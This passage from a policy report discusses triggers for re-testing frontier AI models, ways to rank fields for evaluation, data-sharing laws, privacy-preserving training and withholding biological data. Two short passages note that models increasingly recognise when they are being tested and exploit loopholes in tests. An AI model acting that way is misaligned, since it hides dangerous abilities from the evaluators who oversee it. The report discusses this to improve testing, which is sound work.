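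### What prompts a new test

Test results also go out of date. In the filtering experiments, modest further training on the filtered-out data restored much of the lost ability, so a result from before a data purchase may be a poor guide to the model afterwards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies cover how often to evaluate, mostly after gains in capability or a set period of time.

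Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It assesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google thinks this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, staff consider the model's provenance, size, modality (such as text or images) and general benchmark scores. Provenance might include newly acquired data, but Google doesn't name data as a trigger. A model that had become much better at one closed profession might still get the same scores on general benchmarks.

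Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Earlier versions set a fixed testing interval, which Anthropic (2026) lengthened from three months to six to avoid rushed work. OpenAI ties its safeguards to two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to its released models and some it uses internally.

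The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs extra safety testing, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, using criteria that include the quality or size of the training data. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 asks developers to update their risk reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through further training, and at least every six months for their most capable models.

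| | What prompts a new assessment | Fixed interval | Does new data count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | first release, then material gains | none | not by name |
| Anthropic | release of a significantly more capable model | 3 to 6 months | only through its effect on capability |
| EU rules and code | over 10²⁵ operations, designation, or a material change | 6 months for top models | for designation, and possibly as further training |

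Computing power is a poor way to detect new data. Training takes roughly

$$\text{operations} = 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Further training a 100-billion-parameter model on 151 billion tokens, the size of the dataset behind Comet, takes about 9 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the EU threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company other than the original developer would normally become responsible for the altered model only if it used more than a third of the original computing power. For a model first trained with 10²⁵ operations, one third is about 37 times what this example needs.

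These rules also cover only some kinds of harm. Google assesses risks from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic's separate analyses depend on risks from chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research, but not nuclear weapons. Neither policy would call for a new assessment if a model became much better at loan decisions or much worse at medical ones. The EU has rules for medical devices and credit scoring, but they apply to the finished product rather than to the general model behind it.

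A data trigger would fill part of this gap. It should follow the log-linear relation and require a new test after each tenfold increase in relevant examples, because developers buy data too often to test after every purchase. A developer with 10,000 loan files would have to test its model again after buying another 90,000, but one with a million would not, since the same purchase would add only 9%.

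In a closed field, there may be no test to show a capability gain, and the data purchase is the earliest sign that one is coming. A test also costs least to create at the time of the purchase. A bank already extracting and anonymising 90,000 files could set aside another 2,000 for evaluators and keep them out of the sale. Developers would probably object that a capability trigger already covers any gain that matters. That argument is good in coding, where tests are plentiful, but weaker in closed fields. A purchase trigger would, however, be easy to evade if developers could split purchases or keep them secret, and it would miss expert-written tasks unless it counted those too.

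### Ranking fields

Evaluators can't cover every field, so they need some way to choose. One proposal is to rank fields by the harm a serious error could do, how widely people use AI there, and how little access evaluators have had. The table scores each from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. The scores are illustrations rather than measurements:

| Use of AI | Harm | Deployment | Lack of access | Priority |
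|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting hospital discharge summaries | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80 |
| A bank's private lending model | 3 | 3 | 5 | 45 |
| Controlling a refinery | 5 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Legal research | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |

Although many lawyers use AI, legal research sensibly ranks last because outsiders can already test it with Legal Research Bench and public court opinions. If hospitals began to allow tests and their access score fell from 4 to 2, the score for discharge summaries would drop to 40, below the bank's, and evaluators would rightly move on to higher-ranked uses.

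This scoring method fails badly for catastrophes. Help with nuclear weapons would score 25, the same as the refinery, because few people would ever use a model for it. Catastrophic risks need a separate list because a five-point scale can't show that one such use could kill more people than all the faulty discharge summaries in a decade.

Lack of access is a reason both for and against sending evaluators somewhere, since a test would teach them a lot but they may never get to run one. Mullainathan and Obermeyer spent more than eight years on one project with hospital data. The ranking is therefore more useful to regulators and funders deciding which institutions to press for access than to a team deciding what to test next month. Deployment is also hard to score because firms don't have to announce the models they run in-house.

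Some people would reject the ranking and assign scarce evaluators to the most capable general models. General ability explains much of the variation between models, and one general model may serve hundreds of millions of people. Mythos also found weaknesses in classified systems within hours, which suggests that secrecy doesn't protect a field from a sufficiently capable general model. Testing frontier models also takes more effort than it used to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

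Anthropic has made a similar choice in its own testing. An April version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explained why the company's evaluations of automated research would concentrate on AI research and not on fields such as energy or weapons development. One reason was that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats quickly, which is a good argument for putting it first. Another was that AI research is "more tractable to assess than capabilities in other domains". The second reason is understandable, but if every evaluator followed it, the fields that are hardest to test would stay untested.

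The objection is mostly right about catastrophic misuse and loss of control, where the most capable models probably pose the greatest danger. It is weaker for everyday harm. General ability predicts scores on public benchmarks, but it didn't predict how well models did on NYU Langone's patients, and no test of a leading chatbot would have shown that the Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of cases. The two kinds of testing also compete for staff less than the objection implies. Michigan's test needed doctors, statisticians and the hospital's records, while a test for cyberattacks needs security experts and a lot of computing power.

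Access to real records could also help with testing frontier models. A model may recognise an invented hospital because the charts are too tidy and the clues too convenient. It would have more trouble telling whether real records came from last year's patients or today's, so its behaviour in a test built on old records might be closer to its behaviour in use.

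## Policies for opening data and for withholding it

Governments influence which fields AI masters first whenever they change who may use a field's records. If a lack of records is slowing AI in both medicine and lending, a law that opens hospital charts but not loan files should help AI master medicine sooner. Such laws can have this effect even though most legislators have other aims, such as better research or more competition.

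### The economics of sharing

One person's use of data doesn't leave less of it for anyone else. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a model of economic growth around this property. Suppose 100 equal firms each use only their own data, and a firm's output rises with its data to the power 0.06, so that doubling the data adds about 4%. If every firm could use all the data, each would have 100 times as much and produce about 32% more, without collecting any new data.

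In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms that own data protect customers' privacy too little, and they share too little data because they fear that a rival will use it to replace them. When consumers own their data, the result is close to the best possible, since they can sell it to many firms and hold back what they consider sensitive. This probably fits shopping data better than hospital records. Patients can't easily judge what their charts are worth, and much of the value comes from decisions that doctors made and wrote down.

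The most obvious risk of sharing data is to privacy, because nobody can recall a leaked medical record. Kevin Frazier argues in The Regulatory Review that lawmakers weighed privacy against sharing when storing data was expensive and its later uses were speculative. He now calls excess data hoarding "an anti-social behavior", and wants looser limits on reuse together with stronger security and serious penalties for abuse. He makes the same case for schools, where a California law largely restricts pupils' data to school purposes and so makes it harder to build tutoring systems that learn from pupils' progress over many years. Frazier is right that refusing to share also does harm. But the patients whose records leak may not be the ones who benefit from a better model, so a policy could do more good than harm overall and still be unfair to them.

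Compulsory sharing can also discourage people from collecting data. A short period of exclusive use reduces this problem, as it did for crystallographers who could delay releasing protein structures for a year. The European Health Data Space similarly covers data from research cohorts only after the researchers have published their first results.

The effect on competition is less clear. Open records let a start-up train on the same data as a large firm, but a company with more computing power can get more out of them. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* warns that if a few companies dominate access to private data, they could use it for profiling and marketing and gain too much economic power. OpenMined has an interest in promoting an alternative, since it builds software for sharing data without handing it over.

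### Who must share, and with whom

The main government schemes differ a good deal in whom they oblige to do anything:

| Scheme | Who must share | What | With whom | From when | Is training allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Health Data Space | most holders of health data | records, claims, pathogen data, later genomes and trials | applicants with a permit | March 2029, some types March 2031 | yes, inside secure systems |
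| EU Data Act | suppliers of connected products | data the products generate | the product's user and firms the user chooses | September 2025 | yes, if the user agrees, but not for a rival product |
| UK National Data Library | no general duty | public-sector data | anyone, for open datasets | already running | yes, under open licences |
| UK Health Data Research Service | no general duty | NHS data | approved researchers | projects announced December 2026 | case by case |
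| US Genesis Mission | federal agencies, within existing law | federal scientific data | national laboratories and vetted partners | November 2025 | yes, for scientific models |
| China's dataset programme | public bodies and state firms, under official direction | industrial and other sector data | mainly Chinese developers | 2024 | yes, this is a main purpose |

The EU Data Act matters most for factories. Before the Act, the supplier of an industrial machine could often keep the machine's sensor readings from the factory that bought it. The factory can now have those readings sent to an AI developer. But the Act doesn't force the factory to share anything, and the largest online platforms, including Google and Microsoft, can't receive data this way. Suppliers can refuse in exceptional cases if revealing a trade secret would probably cause them serious economic damage. Since September 12,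 2026, they have had to design new products so that users can easily access the data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving suppliers more room to protect trade secrets, which would make the Act less effective at opening up the data that firms guard most closely.

Britain has no comparable duty. The government wants its National Data Library to be "a single trusted gateway" to public-sector data (Wray, *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*). The library offers collections on subjects such as company information, flooding, house ownership and transport (*National Data Library*). Much of this was already public, so the library mainly makes it easier to find and use. In January, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced pilot projects to join up data from different public bodies, partly with AI (*Targeted energy bill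 support and simpler access to legal guidance*, 2026). These could open up more data, but the library's governance is still changing. Its outside advisers finished their work in September, and it now comes under the Government Chief Data Officer (*National Data Library Expert Advisory Group*, 2026).

The separate Health Data Research Service is closer to the records that medical AI lacks. HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) announced £7.2 million on December 6 for eleven projects that use NHS data. medConfidential points out that the service is funded for only five years. That is a short time to win the trust it needs from general practices, whose objections stopped Foresight.

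The Genesis Mission concerns science rather than professional work. President Trump's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls federal scientific datasets the world's largest such collection and directs the Department of Energy to train scientific models on them. The department must also plan how to add data from universities and approved companies. Outside partners must pass vetting and follow rules on secrecy, privacy and exports. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Data Team* describes a system in which each dataset carries its licence and a record of its origin. Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026) explains that a shared cloud will connect the laboratories' data with their computers.

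By its first anniversary, the Genesis Mission had 297 research projects across 369 institutions and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from its partners, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). These figures measure effort and are little evidence of whether the data has improved any model. One project aims to simulate up to a billion electricity grid scenarios in 24 hours, which depends more on computing than on any utility's private records.

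Funding may limit the mission more than access to data does. LawAI notes that an executive order can't create funding or legal authority, so later steps depend on Congress. FedScoop reports that the department committed an initial $320 million to the shared cloud and to groups building models, including for preparing the laboratories' datasets. But Scientific American observed that the order came amid deep cuts to research grants. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), the mission's head, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. If the reports were right, the government would be funding the use of existing data partly by cutting research that produces new data.

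China relies on state direction. Its National Data Administration runs a three-year plan, ending this month, to put data to use in twelve sectors, including manufacturing, transport and health. By mid-2025 officials had counted more than 35,000 "high-quality datasets" totalling over 400 petabytes. That year the agency that oversees centrally owned companies also presented about 30 datasets from industries such as energy. Competing private banks can have rational grounds for refusing to share data, but state ownership could overcome such refusals because the same owner gains whichever firm benefits. However, the counts don't show how much of the data is new or useful. A manager with a target number of datasets to release might well choose the least valuable ones.

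### An application under the European Health Data Space

Europe's law is the most ambitious of these schemes because it requires holders to share records and explicitly allows AI training. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* lists exemptions only for individuals and firms in the smallest size class, and countries can choose to include them too. Holders can't withhold records just because they contain trade secrets, but the public body that handles applications must refuse access if it can't adequately protect those secrets.

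Suppose a company in Lyon wants to train a model on discharge summaries from several countries. KEI (2026) explains that anyone established in the European Economic Area can apply for a permit, and so can applicants from other countries that offer Europeans similar access. The company files one application, and the authorities check that the purpose is permitted, that the company needs the data it requested, and that its staff are qualified. They have three months to decide, or six for a complex request. They then collect the records from the hospitals and give the company access within two months of receiving them, unless they set a longer period. A permit can last ten years, with one extension of up to ten more.

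Patients can opt out without giving a reason. The law also forbids using the data to advertise, to make hiring decisions, or to deny anyone insurance or credit. Opening health records under these rules should therefore speed up medical AI but do little for AI in banking.

The company has to train its model inside a secure computer system and may download only non-personal data. This could be the most important restriction. The EU's data protection authorities advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so the company might have to leave its model in the system unless it could show that nobody could extract patients' details from it. A developer of a general chatbot would also have to bring its most valuable model into a government-approved system.

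Even an application made on the first possible day, March 26, 2029, would take at least five months under the authorities' normal time limits, plus the time hospitals took to supply the records. If general models' scores on Epoch AI's index keep rising by 14 points a year, they would by then have gained nearly 40 points, almost four times the illustrative 10-point penalty in the forecasting example. The release would then matter mostly for tasks in which general progress can't replace records, such as predicting patients' later outcomes.

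Preparations were still under way in late 2026. Countries have until March 2027 to name the bodies that will handle applications. Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026) reports that the Commission published draft rules for the cross-border network on September 1 and accepted comments until September 29. EP PerMed's *TEHDAS2 Guidelines to Support the Practical Implementation* lists ten guidelines on subjects such as fees, security and the duties of data holders.

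### One round of federated learning

Several technical methods let a developer learn from records without receiving a copy. In *federated learning*, each round has four steps:

1. A coordinator sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains it for a short time on its own records.
3. Each hospital returns its updated numbers, or weights, but no records.
4. The coordinator averages the weights and starts the next round with the result.

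The usual average gives more influence to hospitals with more records:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here *w_k* is a weight after training at hospital *k*, *n_k* is the number of records at that hospital, and *n* is the total number of records. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50. Training moves it to 0.80 at a hospital with 1,000 records and to 0.60 at one with 3,000, and leaves it at 0.50 at one with 6,000. The new shared value is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.56. Training at the smallest hospital raised the weight by 0.30, but that adds only 0.03 to the shared value. If that hospital's patients are unusual, the shared model may work poorly for them.

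Google has used federated learning since 2017 to improve the suggestions on its phone keyboard. A study published in 2022 used it to train a model to outline brain tumours on scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites. The model was 33% better than one trained on public scans at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons would target. Federated learning can work almost as well as pooling the data. In an earlier brain tumour experiment with ten institutions, it reached 99% of the quality of a model trained on all the scans in one place. Scans are fairly uniform, though, and the loss in quality is usually larger when hospitals' records differ a lot.

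Attackers can still sometimes recover details of the training data from the updates or from the finished model, according to findings by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology cited in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026). One protection hides each hospital's update from the coordinator. Every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The random numbers cancel in the total, so the coordinator learns the sum but not the individual updates. This does not prevent leaks from the finished model.

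Klosowski, who founded a company in this business, also points out that the mathematics doesn't settle what happens if a hospital withdraws. The partners need to have agreed whether the others may keep using models that its records helped to train. Federated learning also leaves the competitive reason for refusal in place, because a bank's rivals still get a model that has learned from its loans.

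### Secure enclaves and differential privacy

A secure enclave, like the one OpenMined tested with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, protects data while a computer is working on it. The chip first produces a signed fingerprint of the program it is about to run. The data holder compares this with the fingerprint of the program it approved, and releases the key to its encrypted records only if the two fingerprints match. Apple uses related protections for AI requests that its devices send to its servers. In one test of Nvidia's H100 chips, language models usually ran less than 7% slower in protected mode, although the slowdown can be larger when training across many chips.

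Enclaves protect data only if their hardware is secure. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD chips with equipment costing under $1,000. A hospital that sends records to an enclave therefore still has to trust the data center's operator. An enclave also restricts only who can see the records during training, so information from them may still appear in the finished model's output.

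*Differential privacy* addresses that second problem. It limits how much any one record can change the result:

$$P(\text{result with the record}) \leq e^{\varepsilon} \times P(\text{result without it}) + \delta$$

A smaller *ε* means stronger protection, and *δ* is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If *ε* is 2, a result that had a 1% chance without a patient's record can have at most about a 7.4% chance with it. Developers achieve this by capping each training example's influence and adding random noise to every update. The noise cancels out over many similar examples, but it can hide a pattern that appears in only a few.

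Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, shows how differential privacy can make a model less useful. Google trained the billion-parameter model from the start with an *ε* of 2. It found no sign that the model had memorised its training text, but judged it roughly as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee also covered only single passages of about 1,000 tokens. A patient whose details appear in 50 notes would have much weaker protection unless the developer treated all 50 as one record. Models are also likely to lose the most usefulness on rare diseases, where developers need private records most.

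### The Institute for Progress proposal

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants the US government to combine these methods into a national network. IFP's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025) argues that AI is limited by access to data rather than by how much data exists. The world has digitised some 180 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), while the largest known training set for a language model is about 180 terabytes. Owners withhold the rest because anyone who buys a copy can reuse it endlessly or resell it in competition with them.

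IFP's remedy is "attribution-based control", which would let data owners decide which of a model's predictions their data may support and let users decide which sources contribute to their answers. Owners could then charge for each use, much as musicians earn royalties. IFP compares the plan to ARPANET, the government network that preceded the internet. The defence research agency DARPA would build a first version, the National Science Foundation would subsidise early users, and NIST would write standards.

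The figure of 180 zettabytes is much less impressive than it sounds. It closely matches IDC's industry estimate of all the data the world would create, copy or consume in 2025, which includes streamed films and temporary files. IDC also found that people kept less than 2% of the new data from 2020 into 2021. Even 2% of 180 zettabytes would be 20 million times the largest training set, but nobody knows how much of it could be useful for training a model.

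Even if a million times more data were available, developers couldn't yet train on it. IFP itself points out that 10 to 100 times more data would take 10 to 100 times more computing power. By the same reasoning, a million times more data would take a million times more computing power, even if models stayed the same size. At the fourfold to fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI expects, reaching that level would take nine or ten years.

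The proposal is more convincing if one ignores the volume of data. At IFP's conversion rate of 6 terabytes per trillion tokens, the 118 million patient histories used to train Epic's Comet would fit in less than 1 terabyte. Closed fields lack small, relevant archives with recorded outcomes, and IFP is right that the owners of such archives need a reason to share them. But IFP is too sweeping when it dismisses synthetic data as merely compressed from other data. In mathematics, training on problems with automatically checked solutions has taken models well beyond their original examples.

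IFP also maintains that the technology is ready. The best evidence is FlexOlmo, a 2025 model from the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit. It lets each data owner train a separate part of the model on their own data and switch that part off later. Adding these parts improved average scores by 41% over the shared public model. But the researchers used stand-ins for private data, and managing a few large parts is much easier than managing parts from thousands of hospitals. IFP is also too optimistic in comparing the technology's computing overhead to that of ordinary web encryption. The comparison may hold for enclaves, but homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is typically thousands of times slower for large models.

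Control over each prediction could still solve a problem that the other methods don't address. In the earlier example, two banks refused to license their records because each would have improved its rival's model. A bank might agree if it could exclude its direct competitors and still sell to others, such as insurers or foreign lenders. It would need a way to check that the exclusion worked, and no one has yet demonstrated one at the scale of a leading model.

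### Withholding biological data

Some researchers want governments to restrict access to a small part of biological data. In February 2026, a group including Jassi Pannu and Doni Bloomfield proposed in *Science* a system of "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay at the lowest level, open to everyone. Controls would be stricter for data with more information about what makes a virus dangerous to people, such as how easily it spreads. At the higher levels, only vetted researchers could use the data, on secure computers.

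The proposers' case rests partly on experiments with filtered training data, such as Evo 2, which performed poorly on human viruses. Laboratory measurements are also hard to replace. A developer can generate as many mathematics problems as it needs, but somebody has to run an experiment to learn how a mutation changes a virus. If the restrictions cover only a small share of the data, most biologists will hardly notice them.

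Supporters of open science doubt that the proposal would do so little harm. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020, and Moderna settled its vaccine design two days later. A genome alone might well stay open under the proposal, but laboratories later also published measurements of which mutations helped the virus escape antibodies. Drug makers and health agencies used these measurements to judge which treatments would keep working, though the same information that makes such data useful for defence also makes it dangerous. Vetting would also be hardest for small laboratories and for scientists in poorer countries, who may have no approved secure system and no official to vouch for them.

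Others accept the aim but doubt that withholding data works for long. Public archives already hold much virus data, and people in other countries can keep their own copies. A filtered model can also regain the lost ability through further training, and better general models may need less data to do so. If a future model can recover an ability with a tenth of the data, a leak a tenth as large would do the same damage, so controls would have to tighten as models improve.

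These doubts apply most to recalling data that has already been released. They are weaker for withholding measurements that nobody has made yet, since an attacker can't train on results that never left a secure system. But a country that published a few such datasets could undo much of what the others achieved by withholding theirs.

Privacy rules already restrict training on some biological data. In March 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) told researchers that generative models trained on its controlled human genomic data count as products of that data. Researchers can't share such a model with people who lack approval for the data, or keep it after their project ends. The NIH was concerned that a model might reveal participants' genomes. No developer can sell the public a model trained on these genomes, so the effect on AI is much the same as if the data were restricted as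 hazardous.

Europe, by contrast, will require holders to make data on pathogens that affect human health available from March 2029 and human genomic data from March 2031. The law lets countries add stricter safeguards for human genomic data but doesn't give them that option for pathogen data. It requires a permit for access, bans using the data for work on weapons, and requires the authorities to consider risks to public security. But those authorities are health bodies and may not have anyone who can judge whether a dataset would help a model design a virus.

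### Three policies for two datasets

A medical dataset might contain discharge summaries for a million patients and records of what happened to each of them over the next year. A biological dataset might contain laboratory measurements of how thousands of mutations affect a virus's ability to infect human cells. A government could open everything, open only what has the greatest expected benefit, or open data only with tests attached.

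| Policy | Medical dataset | Biological dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Open everything | fastest progress, but leaks can't be undone | fastest vaccine research, but anyone can train a dangerous model |
| Open by expected benefit | opens under most reasonable estimates | depends on a probability that nobody can measure |
| Open with tests attached | some months of delay, with evidence of benefit and leaks | stays in a secure system unless tests show little added danger |

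Fully opening either dataset is hard to defend. Removing names doesn't reliably protect patients when the summaries describe their lives, and most of the medical benefit is available through secure systems.

The second policy works much better for medicine than for the virus. Suppose that opening each dataset would bring benefits worth $200 million. If a leak of the medical records would cost $400 per patient, or $400 million in total, the expected harm is $4 million if the chance of a leak is 1% and $80 million if it is 20%. Both are less than the benefits, so the government should open the data. For the virus, suppose that the harm is a pandemic costing $10 trillion. If release adds a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic, the expected harm is $10 million and release looks sensible. If it adds a one-in-10,000 chance, the expected harm is $1 billion and release looks reckless. Experts could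 easily disagree by that much, and they couldn't settle the disagreement by looking at past releases.

Tests would replace part of this guesswork. Evaluators of the medical data could set aside a few thousand patients at random and let a developer train on a tenth of the rest. In the earlier example of an archive 1,000 times the size of the public record, a tenth of the records gave two-thirds of the full gain, so a small trial should show fairly well whether the data is useful, and whether the model repeats patients' details, before the government opens the remainder.

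The same arithmetic makes a trial release of the virus data dangerous, because a tenth of the data could provide most of the ability. Evaluators would have to train the trial model inside a secure system, compare it with the best general models, and then delete it. If the data added almost nothing to what general models could already do, the government could open it to researchers, since withholding it would protect nobody. If it added a lot, only vetted laboratories should have it. A finding that the data adds little could also be wrong, because the evaluators might train the model badly or ask the wrong questions, and a later model might learn more from the same data. Since a release would be permanent, the standard of evidence for the virus data should be much higher.

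Testing costs money, requires scarce experts, and would delay useful medical models by some months. These drawbacks seem acceptable for most health data. Europe may not need a new law to try it, because the Health Data Space already allows applicants to use records for testing and evaluating AI and lets the authorities attach specific conditions to each permit.
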